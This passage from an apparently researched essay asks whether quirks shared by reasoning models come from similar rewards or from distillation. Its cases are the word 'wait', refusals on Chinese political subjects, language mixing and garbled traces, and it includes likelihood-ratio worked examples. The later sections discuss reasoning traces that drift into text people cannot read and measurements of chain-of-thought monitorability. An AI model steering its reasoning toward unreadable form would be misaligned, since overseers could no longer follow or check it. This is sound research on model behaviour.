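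If reward produces the quirk, the three copies should end up alike whichever teacher they had. Only the copy whose teacher had the quirk should show it if the quirk is inherited. Without the measurement before reinforcement learning, a copy that learned a habit and then lost it, as Kou and colleagues' small Qwen model did with "Wait," would look as if it had never learned it.

Consistent sampling settings are just as important, because changing them can produce a sixfold difference in how often the same model writes "wait". With the usual amount of randomness for these tests, OLMo-3 wrote the word about 12 times per thousand tokens after reinforcement learning. With less randomness, it wrote it 76.5 times per thousand tokens, partly because more of its responses ran until they hit the length limit.

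A fourth copy could be trained on the first teacher's traces with the quirk edited out. Kou and colleagues similarly replaced every "Wait," in their 512 traces with "Next,". The resulting model wrote "wait" 0.02 times per thousand tokens before reinforcement learning and not once in more than 8 million tokens afterwards. If an edited-out quirk returned during reinforcement learning, that would suggest the teacher's general way of reasoning had made the quirk useful, even without examples of it in the traces.

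Published studies together cover most of the experiment. Li and colleagues compared two teachers on the same problems but added no reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues compared training on traces with training by reward on one base model, but counted words for only one teacher. They also trained two more students. The one taught by QwQ-32B scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, and the one taught by GPT-4o scored 12.5%, below the untrained base model. Counting "wait" in those two students' responses would be an easy first step.

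The complete experiment would take more compute, mostly because of the reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues trained their student on fewer than 16 GPUs in under three hours, or less than 48 GPU-hours. They estimate that reinforcement learning on a model of this size typically takes more than 64 GPUs and 48 hours, or over 3,000 GPU-hours per run.

The experiment would show what can produce a quirk, but not what produced it in a particular company's model. If reward alone never produces the quirk and training on one teacher's traces always does, that would greatly strengthen the case for copying where those traces could plausibly have reached the company's training data. But a large commercial model might respond to reward differently from a small open one, as R1-Zero seems to have done.

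OLMo-3 comes closest to allowing the experiment. Its developers released the checkpoints from every stage, along with one version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and another trained on reasoning traces first. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the rate of "wait" in the first version but raised it only from 3.9 to 4.5 per thousand tokens in the second. Comparing the two can therefore help show how earlier fine-tuning changes the effect of reward.

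But both versions start from a base model that had already been trained on traces, so neither shows what reward does without them. To test that, researchers would have to repeat OLMo-3's mid-training without the traces. The checkpoint from before the traces wouldn't work as a starting point, because it got only about 0.1% of the MATH-500 answers right and reward would have had almost nothing to reinforce.

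The older OLMo-2 7B is a cleaner starting point but a weak one. Its base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per thousand tokens and solved 4.1% of the problems. Qwen2.5-32B is far more capable and wrote the word less than 0.01 times per thousand tokens in Kou and colleagues' tests, so it would be the most practical choice for an experiment on "wait". It is less suitable for other quirks because Alibaba hasn't published its training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether the data included another model's traces.

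## Weighing the evidence, with worked cases

If some of the models that share a quirk were distilled from others, counting every model overstates the evidence that common rewards caused the quirk. The calculation below shows by how much, using illustrative probabilities because nobody has measured the real ones for any quirk.

### How copying weakens a count of models

Suppose each model has a 60% chance of developing a quirk if common reward pressure exists and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Finding the quirk in one model is then 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 times as likely with reward pressure as without it. If the models are independent, these ratios multiply, so finding the quirk in six models is 12⁶, or about 3 million, times as likely.

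Suppose three of the six models are students of a fourth and always copy it. They would share their teacher's quirk with or without reward pressure, so they add no evidence. That leaves three independent models, the teacher and the two unrelated ones, and the ratio falls to 12³, or 1,728 to 1.

Real students copy imperfectly. Suppose a student matches its teacher with probability 0.9 and otherwise develops as an independent model would. If the teacher has the quirk, the student's chance of having it is:

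- 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 with reward pressure
- 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 without it

Each student therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.96 / 0.905, or about 1.06, instead of by 12. Together, the three students raise the ratio only from 1,728 to about 2,060.

A student that differs from its teacher is more informative. If it has a quirk that its teacher lacks, it didn't copy the quirk from that teacher, so in this calculation it contributes the full factor of 12.

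An investigator is rarely sure who taught whom. If t is the probability that a model is the suspected teacher's student, its factor becomes

[t × 0.96 + (1 − t) × 0.6] / [t × 0.905 + (1 − t) × 0.05]

The table applies this to the three suspected students. The last column covers the case where the suspicions are either all right or all wrong, as they might be if the three developers bought their text from the same reseller.

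| Probability of copying | Factor for one suspected student | Ratio for all six models, separate suspicions | Ratio for all six models, linked suspicions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 3 million | 3 million |
| 1% | 10.3 | 1.9 million | 51,000 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 179,000 | 6,600 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 7,500 | 2,600 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2,500 | 2,100 |
| 100% | 1.06 | 2,060 | 2,060 |

Even a 10% suspicion that a model copied the quirk removes most of that model's value as evidence. Without reward pressure, the quirk is so rare that a model showing it would most likely have copied it, even if the chance of copying was small. Linked suspicions weaken the evidence far more, because a single hidden source would explain the quirk in all three models.

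Copying matters most when there are only two models to compare. The likelihood ratio is 144 to 1 if the models are independent, but less than 13 to 1 if one taught the other. A researcher multiplies this ratio by their prior odds to get the final odds. If they started at 10 to 1 against reward pressure, they would end at about 14 to 1 in favour with independent models, but at little better than even with a teacher and its student.

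The calculation also overstates the evidence for reward pressure by treating the 5% chances as independent, when several base models could all pick up a quirk from the same web pages. Three million to one is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate, even for six models that never trained on each other's text.

### Galton's problem

Anthropologists have the same difficulty when they compare cultures, and they call it Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented data on marriage and descent in about 350 societies, and argued from the patterns that societies tend to develop through similar stages. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original".

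Treating related cases as independent can cause large errors. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations. Neither of the two variables affected the other, but neighbouring nations had similar values. Where the similarity was strong, an ordinary regression found a relationship in up to 77% of the simulated datasets, compared with the 5% expected by chance. They also reanalysed twelve published correlations and found that half were compatible with no association.

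One remedy is to choose cases that are largely unrelated. Anthropologists compiled the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, 186 cultures chosen to avoid close relatives. Someone studying reasoning models could likewise keep one model from each distillation lineage, such as R1 but none of the models distilled from it. Claessens and colleagues point out two drawbacks: the sample shrinks, and some connections always remain.

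Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent cases a cluster is worth:

effective number = m / (1 + d × (m − 1))

Here m is the number of cases in the cluster and d is the correlation between them. A teacher and three students with a correlation of 0.9 count as 4 / 3.7, or about 1.1, independent models. Adding the two unrelated models gives about 3.1, close to the three lines in the earlier calculation.

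Other methods keep every case and correct for its place in a family tree, but they work poorly for distillation. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021), which applies such methods to languages, notes that they account for descent but not for contact between neighbours. Reusing a base model's weights resembles descent, but distillation is more like one language borrowing words from another. A family tree of weights would put DeepSeek's Llama students next to Meta's own models and leave out R1, which generated the students' training text.

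An investigator would therefore need to record how models are connected through their weights and through known or suspected teaching. A crude substitute, such as grouping models by their developer's country, would miss the link between the American model Inkling and the Chinese Kimi K2.5. Claessens and colleagues also found that crude controls worked poorly in comparisons of nations. When neighbouring nations were strongly similar, adding latitude to the regression still left a false positive rate above 50%.

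### Refusals on Chinese political subjects

R1 refuses to discuss many subjects that are politically sensitive in China, or answers with a stock statement of the government's position. Some Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output do this too. It is fairly clear that they inherited the habit from R1, because a reward for correct mathematics is unlikely to produce it. However, measurements of how much of the habit the Llama models inherited differ widely.

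Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not flag as unsafe. In nearly every case R1 left its trace empty. It then gave a stock answer favourable to China 97.3% of the time and refused the other 2.7%. R1's students censored almost none of the same prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student censored 0.15% of them, or about 15 prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.25%. The four Qwen students censored between 0.26% and 0.30%.

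Perplexity, an AI search company, got a very different result for the larger Llama student when it tested models on more than 1,000 sensitive prompts in several languages. *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, Perplexity's page for its retrained version of that student, gives the original student a censorship score of 80.53%. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, has Perplexity's figures for other models.

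| Model | Censored in Naseh and colleagues' test | Censored in Perplexity's tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, because they chose the prompts that way | About 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% | About 73% |
| R1's 70B Llama student | 0.15% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not tested | About 5% |
| GPT-4o | Used to select the prompts | 0% |

Different definitions of censorship probably explain much of the gap. Perplexity counted evasive and overly sanitised answers, while Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock answers. A student that reasoned at length and then gave a one-sided answer in its own words might count as censored only in Perplexity's test. The prompts also differ, since about 90% of those in *R1dacted* came from posts on Reddit and Twitter. Perplexity was also promoting a model with the censorship removed, so it benefited from a high censorship score for the original.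 Still, the two results for V3 differ by a factor of about five and those for the Llama student by more than 500, which is hard to explain without running both tests on the same answers.

Like Perplexity, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the student refuses, though it didn't measure a comparable rate. The study counted a topic as forbidden if a model refused at least half of the requests about it. The 70B student refused topics such as Taiwan, human rights and the Covid-19 pandemic, all of which Llama-3.3-70B would discuss.

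The form of the refusals is good evidence of copying. Rager and colleagues found an empty trace in 96% of the student's refusals, and a typical refusal began with the same sentence R1 uses, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question". Naseh and colleagues recorded a student that introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's assistant, before refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square.

Fine-tuning can pass on this behaviour with very few examples. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, to which they had added censored answers about Taiwan. With ten censored answers, the model censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5% and became more likely to censor other Chinese political subjects. Its scores on mathematics and science changed little. Using one fixed refusal for ten different questions, instead of ten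 varied answers, raised the rate from 82% to 98.5%.

The low rates in *R1dacted* therefore suggest that DeepSeek's 804,745 training examples contained few refusals of this kind. That would make sense, since most were reasoning problems that R1 had solved correctly. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the same research to claim that R1's censorship transfers to its students, but on those prompts it transferred in at most three cases per thousand.

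The Llama students almost certainly inherited the refusals they do show from DeepSeek's training text. DeepSeek gave them no other training, and the original 70B Llama doesn't show the same refusals. How often the students refuse is still unsettled, and so is whether DeepSeek intended them to. Rager and colleagues say their method can't distinguish deliberate training from an accident of the data. The conclusion about where the refusals came from would change if the original Llama gave them in the same words under DeepSeek's prompt format, or if DeepSeek published the training examples and they contained nothing similar.

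The same quirk would call for a different conclusion if the models were R1 and one of Alibaba's own Qwen models. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains that Chinese law requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values", so both companies have a reason to train their models to avoid the same subjects. That is convergence, although the shared pressure comes from a government, not from rewards for correct answers. An identical refusal sentence would still suggest copying, because the law doesn't prescribe the wording.

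### Mixing languages within a trace

Some reasoning models switch languages partway through a trace, for example to English while working on a problem in Chinese. DeepSeek reported this in R1-Zero, and OpenAI's o1 reportedly does it too. Convergence explains this better than distillation does, although the switching looks arbitrary enough that one developer's model could have acquired it from another's.

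Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave models the MATH500 problems in Chinese and in English. They ignored formulas, which look the same in both languages, and counted the responses with at least one language switch.

| Model | Type | Chinese problems | English problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | 14.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Assistant | 8.8% | 0% |
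| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning model | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning model | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Assistant | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reasoning model, no example traces | 10.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 27.1% | 0% |
| R1's 8B Llama student | Reasoning model | 23.6% | 0% |
| R1's 32B Qwen student | Reasoning model | 21.2% | 0% |

The direction of the switch matters a lot. R1 didn't switch into Chinese on any of the 500 English problems, so it probably does so on fewer than 0.6% of such problems.

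Six reasoning models in the table mix languages, but they provide only two independent pieces of evidence. QwQ-32B-Preview came out before R1, so it can't have learned from R1, and R1-Zero had no example traces to copy. The other four are later models related to these two or distilled from them. With the illustrative probabilities from earlier, the evidence favors reward pressure by 144 to 1, not the 3 million to 1 we would get by treating all six as independent.

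Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is a third example of language mixing. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) identified the language of each line in models' traces and calculated the entropy of the mix, which is 0 if every line is in the same language and rises as the languages become more evenly balanced. On college mathematics questions in 15 languages, Gemini scored 0.84, while nine Qwen, QwQ and R1-distilled models scored between 0.35 and 0.40. Because Gemini's score is so different, and the public accusations of distillation mention Google's models only as possible teachers, Gemini probably didn't get the habit from R1 or QwQ. The measure is rough, though, because it seems to average over many traces. A model that wrote some traces wholly in English and others wholly in French would score above 0 without ever switching languages within a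 trace.

Li, Xin and colleagues also found direct evidence that reward encourages language mixing. Across checkpoints of a small open model, mixing increased as reinforcement learning went on. Among attempts at the same question, those that mixed languages tended to score higher, so training made them more likely. When the researchers stopped QwQ-32B-Preview from using English on the Chinese version of MATH500, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved its accuracy on problems from China's college entrance exam, so mixing is useful only on some tasks.

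R1-Zero fits this account less well than it should. It mixed languages only slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 and much less often than R1, even though DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language when training R1. Li, Xin and colleagues suspect this is because they always took the model's most likely next token, which may hide a habit that appears when sampling is more random. The case for reward therefore rests more on the small model's checkpoints and DeepSeek's training records than on this comparison.

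Distillation increases language mixing, but apparently not because the student copies mixed traces. On logic puzzles in six languages, Wang and colleagues found that average entropy rose from 0.07 in Llama-3.3-70B to 0.23 in the student distilled from R1, above R1's own 0.15. On the Arabic puzzles, the original Llama scored 0.08 and R1 0.06, but the student scored 0.51. A student that copied R1's rate of mixing wouldn't end up so far above it. DeepSeek had also tried to remove traces with mixed languages from the students' training data.

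A more likely explanation is that traces mostly in English and Chinese taught the student to reason in those languages, and that an Arabic question makes it switch only partly to Arabic. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes something similar in s1, a model fine-tuned on English reasoning examples. When s1 answered questions in four other languages, at least 92.5% of its sentences were purely English. In most of the rest, it quoted a phrase from the question and then reasoned about it in English. So training on a teacher's text can lead a student to mix languages even if the text never does.

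Developers can also deliberately teach models to mix languages. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) used a teacher model that wrote its reasoning in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. Students trained on these traces usually did better than those trained on single-language traces. Two developers who used this method could get models that mix languages in similar ways.

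The best explanation for language mixing in general is that base models learn several languages unevenly and that rewards for correct answers let them switch into the stronger ones. Confidence in this explanation should be fairly high for R1 and QwQ, and somewhat lower for Gemini because little about its training is public. The cause can't be determined for o1, because neither group measured it and OpenAI hides its raw traces, so nobody outside the company can count the switches.

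The details of a language switch could change the verdict for a particular pair of models. Li, Xin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview put English stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer" into Chinese traces, and suggest that these may come from fine-tuning examples. If two models switched from Chinese to the same uncommon English phrase at the same kind of step, copying would be the better explanation for that phrase. The general verdict on language mixing would weaken if reinforcement learning did not increase mixing in several bilingual base models that had never been trained on another model's traces.

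### Traces that become hard to read

Some models write passages in their traces that people can barely follow. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces an example that the testing organisation METR found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. Fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" appear just before the model turns to its final code. The paper also summarises a 2025 study by Jose, which found unreadable passages inside otherwise valid traces from several leading models. Removing these passages made the models considerably less accurate, so the text seems to be useful to them even though people can't read it.

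Nobody has established how common unreadable reasoning traces are across developers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether a person could follow the traces of several leading models on hard tasks, and the traces scored well. That counts against unreadable traces being universal, although an average score can hide rare garbled passages. The authors also work at Google DeepMind, which develops such models.

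Researchers also mean different things by a readable trace. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) marks traces down for length, repetition and backtracking, and tests whether a weaker model can continue from a partial trace. By that standard, a long trace in perfect English could score worse than a short one full of private abbreviations. So rates from different studies can't show whether one developer's models produce less readable traces than another's.

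Sullivan and Koller offer a reason to expect convergence. They define a model's language drift as

drift = average over questions of KL(human text ‖ model's text)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the text that people would write. It grows without limit as the probability the model gives to human-like text approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit under a reward for correct final answers, because such a reward does not depend on the wording of the trace. Supervised fine-tuning limits drift because the loss rises if the model gives too little probability to the examples.

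The proof shows what could happen, which may be quite different from what happens in practice. The limit for fine-tuning can be very large because it depends on how rarely the examples contain ordinary human text. A student model trained on an unreadable teacher's outputs could therefore become unreadable too.

Their experiments are more informative about shared quirks. They trained three small base models on school mathematics, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and repeated each combination with five random seeds. To measure readability, they cut each trace off at ten points and asked other models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. One group of readers was three small assistant models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Two of these are related to models being tested, so they weren't fully independent. The other group was the models from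 the remaining training runs of the same kind. In the table, a negative number means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to read than those from fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Difference for the three assistant models | Difference for readers trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Llama's and Gemma's reasoning traces became harder to read under reinforcement learning, but Qwen's didn't. The Qwen base model could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover a new way of solving a task. That is plausible, but they tested it on only three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the models' traces became as garbled as the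 GPT-5 example.

The last column shows how well models could read traces from other runs with the same starting model, training data and method. Llama models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at this than fine-tuned ones, and so were the Gemma models. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that each run drifted in its own direction. If they are right, similar rewards could make two developers' models equally hard to read, but would be unlikely to give them the same strange vocabulary.

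Convergence is therefore the leading explanation when two models share only a tendency towards terse or garbled traces. This explanation deserves only moderate confidence, because the direct evidence comes from very small models. Copying is less likely when the supposed teacher is a closed model such as GPT-5, since another developer would need access to its raw traces. The evidence is too limited to settle the question for any particular pair of large commercial models.

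If two models shared a private vocabulary, using the same odd fragment at the same kind of step when other models of the same age didn't, copying or a common base model would be a much more likely explanation than similar rewards. An investigator could also adapt Sullivan and Koller's reading test by giving the supposed teacher's garbled passages to the supposed student and to equally capable models from unrelated families. Copying would become the leading explanation if the student guessed the answers much more often than the unrelated models did, and its base model, before any training on traces, showed no such advantage.
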